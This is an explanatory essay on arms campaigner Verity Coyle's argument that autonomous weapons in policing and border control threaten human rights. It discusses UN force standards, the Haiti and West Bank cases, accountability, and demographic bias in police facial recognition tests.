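# Verity Coyle on the human-rights harms of autonomous weapons in policing and border control

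## Verity Coyle's case and the weapons it concerns

An autonomous weapons system detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs, without an immediate human command. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mostly as weapons of war. Verity Coyle, an arms-control campaigner, argues that they would also be dangerous in policing and border control, where they would threaten the rights to life, dignity and non-discrimination. She concludes that human rights law has to govern them alongside the laws of war.

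Coyle is deputy director for arms in the Crisis, Conflict and Arms division of Human Rights Watch, an international research and advocacy organisation. According to her staff profile, Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle*, she was previously senior adviser on military, policing and security at Amnesty International, a human rights movement. She made the main statements described below on Amnesty's behalf in 2021, 2022 and 2023. An older biography, the Stimson Center's *Verity Coyle*, also lists ten years at Amnesty's British section, where she led teams working on the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations, and a seat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. She speaks as an advocate, not as an engineer or a lawyer, so her technical claims need support from other sources.

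### The argument in outline

The argument is older than Coyle's versions of it. Rasha Abdul Rahim, then an Amnesty arms campaigner, called for a ban "both on the battlefield and in policing" in Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015). In the briefing supporting that call, Amnesty listed the rights to life and security of person and the prohibition of torture among the rights at risk. Coyle gave Parliament the same list eight years later, in nearly the same words.

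Her first prominent statement accompanied a publicity campaign that Amnesty International (2021) and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched on 2 November. The campaign, "Escape the Scan", was a filter for Instagram and Facebook that imitated a weapon's facial recognition and movement sensors. In the press release, Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, Coyle called life-or-death decisions by machines "an assault on human dignity". She also warned of "digital dehumanisation", the campaigners' term for reducing people to data points for machines to process and act upon. Her quoted words mention human rights but not police or borders. The two organisations jointly warned that recognition technology could be "disastrous" in law enforcement and border control.

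Coyle was making the connection herself by 7 September 2022, when she addressed the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, a group of British parliamentarians. Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) prints her statement. She said that military and other security forces were increasingly using new digital technologies to apply force, and she named law enforcement, border security, immigration enforcement, private security and counterterrorism as well as armed conflict. She expected that people would lose control over force, nobody would be able to explain or predict particular decisions, responsibility for violations would become uncertain, and biased algorithms would discriminate.

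Coyle's account of these harms rests partly on her claim to the group that technology will "never" reproduce all the human abilities that the law on force presupposes, such as reading the intention behind a person's actions or responding to a situation as it changes. This is the premise in her case most open to challenge, because she is predicting the limits of systems that nobody has built yet. But even if a machine read intentions better than most police officers do, it would still be unclear who should answer for its mistakes and whether a person should ever be killed on the basis of a computer's calculation.

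Coyle made her case most fully in oral evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) on 27 April. She opened by rejecting lethality as the only measure of danger. A swarm of machines that killed nobody but immobilised people and automated surveillance could, she said, be "highly oppressive". This matters for policing because much police equipment is less-lethal, such as tear gas and electric-shock darts. These weapons are meant to hurt, disable or disperse people without killing them, although they sometimes do kill.

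Later in the session, Coyle explained why a debate about armies also matters for policing. The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, deal only with military use, but she said that "everything that starts in the military eventually ends up in police forces". Her examples were tear gas and kinetic impact projectiles, such as rubber and plastic bullets. These examples support a narrower claim, that police adopt the military weapons that suit crowds and suspects, and her argument needs only that. They don't show that every military weapon reaches the police, and cruise missiles have not. She concluded that existing law is not enough and that states should negotiate a treaty.

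### What makes a weapon autonomous

Coyle defines autonomous weapons by how they work, not by the type of machine. Sensors gather information, a computer compares it with a target profile (a pattern of data such as heat, shape, movement or a face), and a match triggers force without human intervention at that step.

Meaningful human control means that a person understands a use of force well enough, and has enough power over it, to judge it and answer for it. In her 2022 statement, Coyle gave two conditions she described as widely recognised: people must control how long and over what area the system operates, and they must understand its target profile well enough to foresee what might trigger it by mistake.

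International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, is one of two bodies of law relevant to the subject, and it applies only in armed conflict. Speaking for Human Rights Watch about the US military in 2026, Coyle said in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that the law's main requirements are that forces distinguish civilians from combatants and do not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain.

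International human rights law governs how states must treat people in peace and in war. It applies when a police officer decides whether to shoot, where there are no combatants and no military gain to weigh.

Between an ordinary gun and an autonomous weapon lie several stages, and a person gives up something different at each.

With an ordinary remote-controlled weapon, a human operator watches through a camera, picks the target, aims and fires from a distance. The operator loses the chance to talk to the targeted person face to face, but still makes every decision about force.

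With software-assisted aiming, the operator picks the target and authorises the shot, then software tracks the target and fires when it calculates that the shot will hit. The operator no longer chooses the exact moment of firing and, unless the system allows a late cancellation, loses the last opportunity to hold back.

An autonomous weapon also removes the human decision to hit a particular person at a particular place and moment. People still decide to switch the system on, and may restrict the area, the duration or the kinds of target.

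The same hardware can fall at different points on this scale. Coyle's example in 2022 was the Predator, an American armed drone. Usually a pilot flies it remotely, studies the camera footage, selects a target and decides to strike. If a second computer analysed the footage, instructed the drone and activated the strike, the process would be autonomous, though the aircraft would look the same. The process can also run across several connected machines, so an inspector who examined only the gun might not notice that the process was autonomous.

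Autonomy is also slightly different from loss of control, and Coyle had trouble with the distinction in 2023. When a peer asked whether she would ban Phalanx, which defends Royal Navy ships against incoming rockets and aircraft without human intervention, she answered that she would if it targeted humans. She later said that she had misspoken and that Phalanx should be regulated, not banned, because it works within a defined time and space, people can switch it off, and it does not learn or alter its own limits. Her corrected position leaves room for autonomous weapons aimed at objects but very little for police use of them, because police use weapons almost exclusively on people, as Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) points out.

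States have not agreed on any of these boundaries. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who testified alongside Coyle in 2023, complained that some governments set "almost sci-fi requirements" for autonomy, which lets them develop and test such weapons without calling them autonomous.

### Armed machines in policing and at borders

The deadliest recent case involves remotely operated weapons. Reuters (2026) reported that Haitian security forces have attacked gangs since March 2025 with explosive-carrying quadcopters (small four-rotor drones), often over densely populated parts of the capital. Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes* (2026). Seventeen of the dead were children, and at least 43 were adults who apparently belonged to no criminal group.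 Security forces and private contractors operated the drones, according to ICTJ's *Human Rights Watch Details Deaths and Injuries of Police Drone Attacks* (2026). IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that the task force in charge is outside the normal oversight of the national police, and that recorded attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January.

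Haiti both supports and challenges Coyle's argument. It bears out her prediction that battlefield methods reach law enforcement, with a weapon far more destructive than tear gas. But people were flying these drones, which did not prevent the deaths, and a rule limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered the operations. The involvement of a special task force and a contractor was enough to blur responsibility without autonomous machines.

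Most of the other examples come from Israel. In 2018, Israeli forces began using a drone that can fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza, and in 2021 they sent a robot with a machine gun to the Gaza frontier, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). Abdul Rahim called the drones "semi-autonomous" in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*, and press reports gave the robot the same label. That label is not evidence that software chose whom to gas. A drone that steadies itself in the air while a soldier releases the gas might be called semi-autonomous, but it is a remote weapon on the scale above.

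The West Bank turrets are the best-documented case. In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a weapon at a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron that can shoot stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army told the newspaper *Haaretz* that it was examining remote systems for crowd dispersal and that this did not include live gunfire. By early October two similar turrets, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, stood on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. The operators are soldiers, but dispersing protesters is effectively police work.

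*Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) describes how soldiers and software divide the work of firing at Al-Aroub. Soldiers inside the tower select a person in the crowd and can lock the turret onto a part of the body. The system fires only after algorithms have assessed wind speed, distance and velocity. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said that there is always "a man in the loop" who decides on the target. A resident, Kamal Abu Hishesh, told Euronews (2022) that a soldier presses a button and the gun "fires by itself". Both descriptions can be true, because the software chooses the moment to fire once the soldier has given permission. Euronews called the weapon both "remote-controlled" and "autonomous" in a single sentence. Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the turrets, classed them as remote-controlled.

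The army and the company say that the turrets keep soldiers out of danger, reduce inaccurate fire and let the operator aim at less sensitive parts of the body. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions. This is a serious argument for turrets that fire sponge-tipped bullets, but a weaker one for those that fire tear gas, which drifts. Residents told the Los Angeles Times that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas and fired without warning, and one shopkeeper described keeping doors and windows shut. Scharre also thought that, without international norms, it was only a matter of time before such systems carried deadly force.

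The newspaper compares the turrets with remote-controlled guns that South Korea has used along its border with North Korea, but that border is more a military frontier than a police one.

These cases show that armed machines have entered crowd control and anti-gang operations, and that software already times the shot at Al-Aroub, but none is a confirmed use of a fully autonomous weapon by police or border guards. They cannot show how a weapon that chose its own human targets would behave in a street, or that it would do worse than the people who flew drones over Port-au-Prince. Coyle did not claim otherwise, and when a peer asked her in 2023 for an example of a killer robot in operation anywhere, the closest she could offer was the Kargu-2, a Turkish military drone whose autonomous functions an operator can turn on and off. Her case about policing is therefore preventive, and it has to rest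 on what the law requires of anyone who uses force, because there is no record of harm from such weapons.

Waiting for a confirmed case is a problem because it can be hard to tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously. Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who testified in the same session, said that a UN report had identified the Kargu-2 drone as the first autonomous weapon used, but that it was not clear whether the drone had been in autonomous mode. He added that manufacturers tend to advertise full autonomy because it sells, then revise the specifications once they get publicity. A police turret would pose the same problem. The guns at Al-Aroub already combine a camera, tracking software and a computer-timed shot, and if an engineer replaced the soldier's choice of target with an automatic match, they would look the same to the people below.

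## Why force by police and border guards must meet human rights law

Police officers who shoot someone have to justify it by what that person was doing at that moment, while soldiers at war often do not, because they may attack an enemy fighter simply for being one. Coyle's argument about policing depends on this difference, since the weapons she fears would use force on anyone who matched a target profile.

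The rules for police come mainly from two documents. The first is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana. The second is *General comment No. 36* (2019), in which the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets that treaty's ban on taking life arbitrarily. Neither document is a treaty, but the Covenant binds the states that have joined it, and the Committee expects police operations to comply with the Basic Principles. National laws can fall short of these standards. In the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014), Christof Heyns, the South African lawyer who then held that post, called for a concerted effort to bring domestic laws on police force up to the international standards.

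The Basic Principles cover anyone who exercises police powers, including soldiers and state security forces, so they cover border guards even when those guards are military personnel. Governments cannot set them aside in a public emergency.

### The test for using force

| Step | UN Basic Principles | General Comment 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful aim | Principles 5 and 9: force must serve a legitimate objective. Officers may use firearms only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to stop or arrest someone who gravely threatens life. | Paragraphs 12 and 19: national law must define the grounds for killing precisely. Police may use potentially lethal force only to protect life or prevent serious injury. |
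| Non-violent means first | Principle 4: officers must try these as far as possible, and may use force only if other means fail or hold no promise. | Paragraph 14: officers may use even less-lethal weapons only where milder measures have failed or clearly cannot work. |
| Necessity | Principle 9: officers may use firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient. | Paragraph 12: potentially lethal force must be strictly necessary against an imminent threat. |
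| Proportionality | Principle 5: force must be in proportion to the offence and the objective, and officers must minimise injury. | Paragraph 12: a disproportionate killing can be arbitrary even if national law allows it. |
| Warning | Principle 10: officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning before firing, with time to heed it, unless that would be too dangerous or plainly pointless. | Paragraph 13: police operations should comply with the Basic Principles, which include this duty. |
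| Intentional killing | Principle 9: only when "strictly unavoidable" to protect life. | Paragraph 12: only if strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. |

Force must meet all of these requirements, and they become stricter as the force becomes more dangerous. An officer may grab a fleeing shoplifter but may not shoot one. In the Committee's example, guards may not use potentially lethal force to stop a prisoner from escaping if the prisoner poses no serious and imminent threat to anyone.

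### A runner at a border post

Suppose that a person runs towards a border post carrying an object that the guards cannot identify.

Border guards first need a lawful aim for using force. Stopping an unauthorised crossing may justify blocking the way or making an arrest, but it does not justify gunfire, because crossing a border does not in itself threaten anyone's life. A sensor could measure the position, speed and direction of a person running across the border, but those readings might be identical for an attacker, a smuggler and someone fleeing an attacker.

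Next, the guards must consider whether they can avoid force by shouting, closing a gate, taking cover or waiting. Sensors could measure the distance and the seconds available, and a machine could operate the gate. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that machines are unlikely to be able to defuse a standoff as a person could. This is now one of the report's weaker claims, because AI systems can hold spoken conversations in many languages, and one might ask the runner to stop in a language that no guard on duty speaks. Experiments would be needed to show whether it could calm a frightened person in a few seconds.

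Whether force is necessary depends on whether the object is a weapon and whether the runner is about to use it. Image-recognition software could estimate the probability that the object is a gun, perhaps better than a tired guard at night, but even a correct identification would not show what the runner intended to do with it. Better cameras would also not solve a problem raised by Human Rights Watch: people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, which may then classify their fear as a threat.

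If some force is necessary, the guards must still decide how much. They have to weigh the danger against the likely injury, and consider whether the runner is a child and whether anyone is standing behind the runner. Sensors could estimate height and detect bystanders. Heyns, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, thought robots were especially good at quantitative questions but limited in making the qualitative judgements that human life often demands.

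A loudspeaker could deliver the warning, and a microphone could confirm that it sounded. The guards would also need to judge whether the runner had heard it, understood it and had time to obey. Before shooting to kill, they must be satisfied that nothing less would save a life, and stay ready to change their minds. If the runner drops the object, killing may no longer be justified, and a machine might detect the drop sooner than a guard would.

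In an armed conflict, a soldier at the post who identifies the runner as an enemy fighter may generally shoot without waiting for an imminent threat, attempting an arrest or giving a warning, even if the fighter is carrying bread. The soldier must not attack someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and must not attack civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the hostilities.

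Proportionality also means different things in policing and in war. In policing it protects the person the officer wants to stop, while in war it protects civilians and does not count the fighter's own death as a harm to be weighed. In *Defending the Boundary*, the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute that studies both bodies of law, contrasts the duty to "individuate" force under human rights law with the scope for "categorical killing" under the laws of war.

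A target profile is much better suited to categories than to individual conduct, so someone can believe that an autonomous weapon might be lawful on a battlefield and still oppose giving it to the police. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, accepts that such weapons could comply with the rules on fighting, but wants people to keep making decisions that involve complex and conflicting values. Human Rights Watch doubts that the weapons would be lawful even on a battlefield, because many fighters wear no uniform and soldiers have to infer who they are from their behaviour.

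In wartime, the right to life still applies alongside the laws of war, but the Committee treats killings that comply with those laws as generally not arbitrary. A government can therefore benefit from describing a police operation as a war, so which rules apply must depend on the facts, not on the government's description.

### Can a machine keep reassessing?

In its April 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, which does not carry Coyle's name, Amnesty International argued that only a human being can lawfully decide to use force, lethal or otherwise, because officers must continuously assess intentions, threat levels and group dynamics to avoid or minimise force as a situation changes. Amnesty said that a weapon programmed in advance for particular situations could not do this, and that one that adapted to subtle changes in behaviour would be inherently unpredictable and therefore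 outside meaningful human control.

The first half of Amnesty's dilemma is sound for simple triggers, such as a gun that fires at any warm, moving shape, but much weaker for modern image-recognition systems. Developers commonly train a model and then fix its internal settings before anyone uses it. Such a model does not learn during use, but it can still respond differently to each new camera image, so it could stop classifying the runner as a threat once the object hit the ground.

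The second half is better supported. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), wrote that an autonomous weapon may surprise its users because it may learn from experience or meet situations that nobody foresaw. Locking the weapon's settings prevents only the learning. Taddeo similarly told the House of Lords that an unfamiliar environment can trigger unwanted behaviour, that opponents can manipulate AI systems fairly easily, and that better knowledge of the systems will not solve these problems, according to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

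Unpredictability comes in degrees, and testers can measure some of it. Lord Houghton, a former professional soldier on the committee, suggested that an external board could approve weapons that repeated tests had shown to be 99.9 per cent fail-safe. Taddeo agreed with the approach but said nobody yet had the criteria for such decisions.

A high score can also mislead when real attackers are rare. If 10,000 people approached a border post in a year and one was an attacker, a weapon that misjudged one harmless person in a thousand would fire at about ten harmless people and at most one attacker. Targets are easier to identify for the ship-defence systems that the Lords discussed because, as Blanchard observed, a piece of metal approaching a ship at 600 miles an hour is very probably the right target.

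Amnesty also relies on the Human Rights Committee's statement that "lack of predictability" can make a killing arbitrary. The Committee took that phrase from earlier cases about detention, so applying it to the behaviour of software extends its original use. The Committee's own conclusion on autonomous weapons is more cautious than Amnesty's. It says states should not develop them or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on governments that want the weapons, but leaves open the possibility that one could meet it.

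### Would machines show more restraint?

Human officers are unpredictable too, and some of them kill unlawfully. Heyns acknowledged that machines might avoid mistakes and even atrocities that people commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge, and he called human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low". He argued that machines should be compared with human beings in the same situation, not with perfect obedience to the law.

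Heyns was writing about war, but in one respect the objection is stronger in policing. Officers often justify a shooting by the danger to themselves. A machine has no life of its own to defend, so it could wait until the runner was close enough for the object to be identified, even at the risk of being blown up. With no guard in danger, only a threat to other people could justify lethal force, so the machine would also have fewer lawful grounds for shooting.

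Human Rights Watch replies that machines would also lack most people's natural inhibition against killing. Compassion can hold back even a frightened or angry officer. The organisation concedes that the right to life does not specifically require compassion, and much of its evidence for the inhibition comes from soldiers in war. It also argues that people, unlike machines, can understand and face the consequences of their actions. This is a good reason to want a person in charge, but it does not show that the person would shoot fewer innocent people.

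Most of the restraint promised for autonomous weapons comes from distance, which a remote-controlled weapon also provides while leaving the decision to a person. An operator in a bunker can wait for a runner to come closer as safely as a machine can. The operator may still be angry, tired or prejudiced, so an autonomous weapon might be more consistent, and it would certainly be faster. But the safety of officers is only a reason to move them out of the line of fire, not to let a machine decide whether to use force.

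### Less-lethal weapons and protests

A police force might also restrain its machines by fitting them with electric-shock darts or nets instead of guns. The Basic Principles encourage states to develop incapacitating weapons so that officers kill fewer people. But Coyle told the Lords that lethality is not the only measure of danger. Every person immobilised by the swarm she described would still have a right not to suffer unnecessary force.

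The law supports Coyle's concern about less-lethal weapons. Under the Basic Principles, states must carefully evaluate incapacitating weapons for the danger to uninvolved people, and the Human Rights Committee wants independent testing and trained users. Heyns warned the UN General Assembly in 2014 that officers might point to the label "less lethal" and fail to ask whether they were using more force than the situation required (Common Dreams, 2014). The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, expects police to overuse robots armed with less-lethal weapons more than robots armed with lethal ones, because the stakes seem lower and because it is hard to pick out the right person in a riot. Coyle told the Lords that police already use tear gas and kinetic impact projectiles in ways that in many cases amount to torture or other ill-treatment.

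Protests are the hardest setting for an autonomous weapon. Officers dealing with an unlawful but peaceful assembly must avoid force or, where that is not practical, keep it to the minimum. At a violent assembly, they may use firearms only against people who meet the ordinary test for using them. Officers therefore have to distinguish between individuals in a moving crowd. Human Rights Watch, drawing on the Human Rights Committee's 2020 comment on peaceful assembly, notes that pushing and shoving need not count as violence, and that peaceful protesters may wear helmets or gas masks or carry mock weapons. A camera could detect a punch without necessarily showing who was acting in self-defence.

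In that 2020 comment, the Committee said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against an assembly without meaningful human intervention. This goes further than its general position on the right to life, which left room for weapons shown to comply. But the wording covers only lethal force, a limit that Coyle objects to. That same year, Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, repeated a broader recommendation that also covered less-lethal force.

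Autonomous weapons could also affect people who never encounter one. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they seldom used it. Armed human police can intimidate protesters too, but a government with autonomous weapons would no longer need many officers willing to act against a crowd. The Basic Principles protect officers who refuse unlawful orders to use force, but this safeguard has no effect when no officer is needed to carry out the order.

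### Who answers for an unlawful shot?

Suppose the border weapon fires and kills the runner, and the object turns out to be a rolled blanket. Principle 24 requires governments to hold superior officers responsible for unlawful force by their subordinates if the superiors knew or ought to have known about it and failed to do everything they could to stop it or report it.

Human Rights Watch tests this rule by treating the weapon's operator as its commander. The operator might have been unable to foresee this particular mistake, and therefore unable to prevent it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Amnesty reaches a similar conclusion and uses Heyns's term for the result, an "accountability vacuum".

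The accountability vacuum is smaller than the term suggests, because Principle 24 concerns officials and an investigator can ask whether the officer who switched the weapon on was entitled to do so. If earlier tests had shown that the weapon mistook blankets for rifles, the officer who deployed it and the superiors who approved it would bear serious responsibility. Lord Houghton told the witnesses that legal responsibility stays with the person who delegates authority to an autonomous system. Taddeo worried that an officer might unfairly have to take responsibility for something that the officer neither controlled nor understood. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone followed reasonable procedures and the weapon still killed the wrong person. Courts might then find nobody guilty, as they sometimes do after a human officer makes an honest mistake, but an autonomous weapon could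 repeat its mistake at every post that used the same software.

Victims also have a right to a remedy, which covers more than punishment. Under the Basic Principles, they or their dependants must have access to an independent process, including a judicial one. The UN Human Rights Committee says states must investigate potentially unlawful killings, normally through a criminal inquiry, examine the responsibility of superiors, and provide full reparation where they find a violation. A state could pay compensation without convicting anyone, and it remains responsible even when it authorises a private company to use force. The runner's family could therefore still obtain a remedy.

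Suing the manufacturer could be harder. Human Rights Watch cites American rules that shield defence contractors from many claims, but by its own account those rules concern military equipment and military action, so they are weak evidence about police weapons. Its practical objection, that few victims have the money or the technical information to bring such a case, applies more readily to policing.

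Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a machine would record everything, whereas a guard may forget or lie. Good records would help the family, though a remote weapon or a body camera could provide many of them too. Taddeo distinguished between tracing a harmful outcome to a particular weapon, which she hoped would be possible, and explaining why the weapon caused it, which might not be. The video could show the blanket and the log could give the exact moment of firing, but the Committee also expects states to establish why the person who died was targeted. If no engineer could reconstruct why the software had classed a blanket as a threat, the investigators could not give the family those reasons and would struggle to assure anyone else approaching the border that it would not happen again.

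## Target profiles, bias and human dignity

In the border example, the weapon fired because its readings of the runner matched its target profile. Coyle's warning about discrimination is largely about such profiles. In her 2023 evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, one question she raised about any targeting system was what biases were "baked into the system". She gave the example of training data that under-represents some people. Bias can also enter at several later points.

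### From data to force

Engineers first collect data, such as photographs of faces or, in Catherine Connolly's examples in Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), measurements of weight, heat and movement. If the data includes few people from a minority, software trained on that data may be worse at telling members of that minority apart.

To build a profile for finding particular people, police would load a watchlist of faces, many probably from their own records. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces can already search more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. When police arrest one group more often than others, more of its faces enter the records, and an innocent passer-by from that group has more lookalikes on the list. Officials can skew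 a border watchlist in the same way, by listing people of some nationalities on weaker evidence. They might also add data that people gave for another purpose. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) mentions armed conflicts in which people hand over biometric data in exchange for humanitarian aid.

Once the weapon is running, a sensor takes a reading of each person and software scores how closely the reading resembles the profile. The score depends on light, distance and angle as well as on the person. It may also become less reliable when police use software developed for a different setting, a problem Privacy International calls "transfer context bias".

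A person also has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system declares a match. A low threshold flags more of the people the police are looking for, but also more of everyone else. If innocent members of one group tend to score higher, a low threshold will flag more of them.

A match in an autonomous weapon triggers force, whereas a match in police face recognition gives an officer a name to check or a person to approach.

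A target profile can go wrong in different ways depending on what it describes. A profile of a named person needs biometric data such as a face, and its typical error is to pick out someone who looks similar.

A target profile can cover every human being without using names or faces. Amnesty International UK gave the example of Chinese drone swarms that operators could program to attack anything with a body temperature. Bias in face recognition would not affect such a weapon because it detects heat, but it would not distinguish a child from an attacker. It could still discriminate because of where it is placed. A heat-triggered gun on a migration route would hit mostly migrants, even if its sensor detected everyone equally well.

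A third kind of profile is meant to infer a threat from an object, a way of moving or a facial expression. Privacy International calls software that infers emotions or intentions "deeply unreliable even in controlled settings", and says that even advanced militaries struggle to tell a walking cane from a gun. Better image recognition will probably reduce mistakes about canes. Mistakes about intentions are harder to reduce, because engineers need training pictures labelled to show who was dangerous, and those labels may come from officers' past judgements. If the officers were quicker to see a threat in young Black men, the software could reproduce that bias.

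### An invented crowd

In an invented example, 20,000 people walk past an armed camera. Ten of them are on its watchlist, and it correctly matches nine. It also wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of the 16,000 people in the majority group, or about 16 people, and 0.5 per cent of the 4,000 people in a minority group, or about 20.

The camera has made 45 matches, and 36 of them are wrong, so four out of five people the system fires at are the wrong ones. Yet it misidentifies fewer than one innocent person in 500. The minority makes up a fifth of the crowd but suffers over half of the errors.

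Even without the bias, most matches would be wrong. If the minority's error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, its false matches would drop from 20 to about 4, but 20 of the remaining 29 matches overall would still be false. As with the rare attacker at the border post, this is mainly because the search is for only 10 people among 20,000.

Real systems can do much better than this. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial on London's railways, with one false match and no arrests made directly from face recognition. A weapon with the same record would have attacked at least one wrong person, with no arrests to offset that harm.

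### What tests of police face recognition found

The most useful recent evidence on bias is in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that British police were using to search the Police National Database. It compared photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, film extras and police cadets) with about 180,000 custody photographs, which were divided evenly between Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,914 of the searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false.

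The National Physical Laboratory has since tested a different company's software on street video, in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The video shows volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among ordinary crowds. Both tests reused material that the Laboratory had gathered in the summer of 2022 for an earlier study of London and South Wales police systems (National Physical Laboratory, 2023).

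The table gives the share of searches, or of walks past the camera, that produced a false match against a list of about 180,000 faces. The two products score faces on different scales, so their thresholds are not comparable.

| Group | Database search, threshold 0.8 | Street video, threshold 50 | Street video, threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
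| Asian women | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 0.52% | 0.17% |

In the database search, the error rate was 0.04 per cent for white people as a whole and 5.5 per cent for Black people, a far wider gap than in the invented crowd. Such an error puts at risk the person whose old photograph comes up, who usually belongs to the same group as the person the police are looking for. When a street camera makes the error, the passer-by is at risk instead.

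Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match from the database search, but it also made the software miss more people who were in the database: about 13 per cent of Black volunteers, 9 per cent of white volunteers and 2 per cent of Asian volunteers. In 2021, Amnesty and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that recognition systems had failed to recognise women, people of colour and people with disabilities. For a weapon with a watchlist, failing to recognise someone is less dangerous than a false match, because the person is not attacked. The failure becomes the more dangerous error if the weapon has to recognise something, such as a wheelchair or raised hands, in order to hold its fire.

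Police sometimes prefer a less safe setting. Wilding and Boffey reported that British forces had successfully lobbied to use a facial recognition system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. If police chose a weapon's threshold in the same way, outsiders might not learn of the bias until people had been injured.

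In the street results, the Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at threshold 55, but there were only seven false alerts at that setting, too few to reveal a difference even if one exists. Three volunteers, none of them white, set off all seven. At threshold 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups was significant.

Newer software can be less biased. The Home Office bought a replacement for the database software and said it had "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) supports this claim for a range of thresholds, at which the replacement found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people in the database and made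 no false matches for any group. Cognitec, which made the older software, also says in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later upgrades greatly reduced its bias. However, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that differences between groups persist in the latest US government tests of software that checks a face against a single claimed identity.

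### From a police camera to a weapon

These tests apply directly only to weapons that would search for named people by their faces. They do not measure how well a machine can recognise a threat, or whom a weapon guided by a heat sensor would hit.

Even for face recognition, the test conditions were easy. The street test compared each volunteer with a good photograph taken on the same day, in bright weather, and the organisers had asked people not to look down at their phones. The system still recognised between 84 and 93 per cent of listed volunteers depending on the day of filming, a slightly wider range than that between groups defined by ethnicity and gender together. A border weapon might have to identify someone wearing a scarf at night from an old photograph.

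The Laboratory also tested the software without the officers who normally check its results. That makes its figures more relevant to autonomous weapons, since nobody would check a match before the weapon fired.

The Laboratory's standard of fairness applies less well to weapons. The Laboratory can call a system equitable despite a real difference between groups if the difference has no serious consequences for the people affected. With a watchlist of 1,800 faces and a threshold of 45, it expected about one Black woman in 2,000 to set off a false alert, a significantly higher rate than for other groups. It still judged the system equitable because the rate was below the limit of one in 1,000 suggested in national police guidance. That may be reasonable when a false alert leads to a short conversation with an officer. Applied to a weapon, the same limit would allow almost 20 wrongful attacks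 in the invented crowd.

Human officers misidentify people too, and some are prejudiced. A machine's bias may be easier to measure, because testers can run thousands of searches on the same software, and easier to correct, because its maker can release an upgrade. Taddeo argued in her evidence to the Lords, however, that AI systems make mistakes as people do but on a much larger scale.

### Would better data solve the problem?

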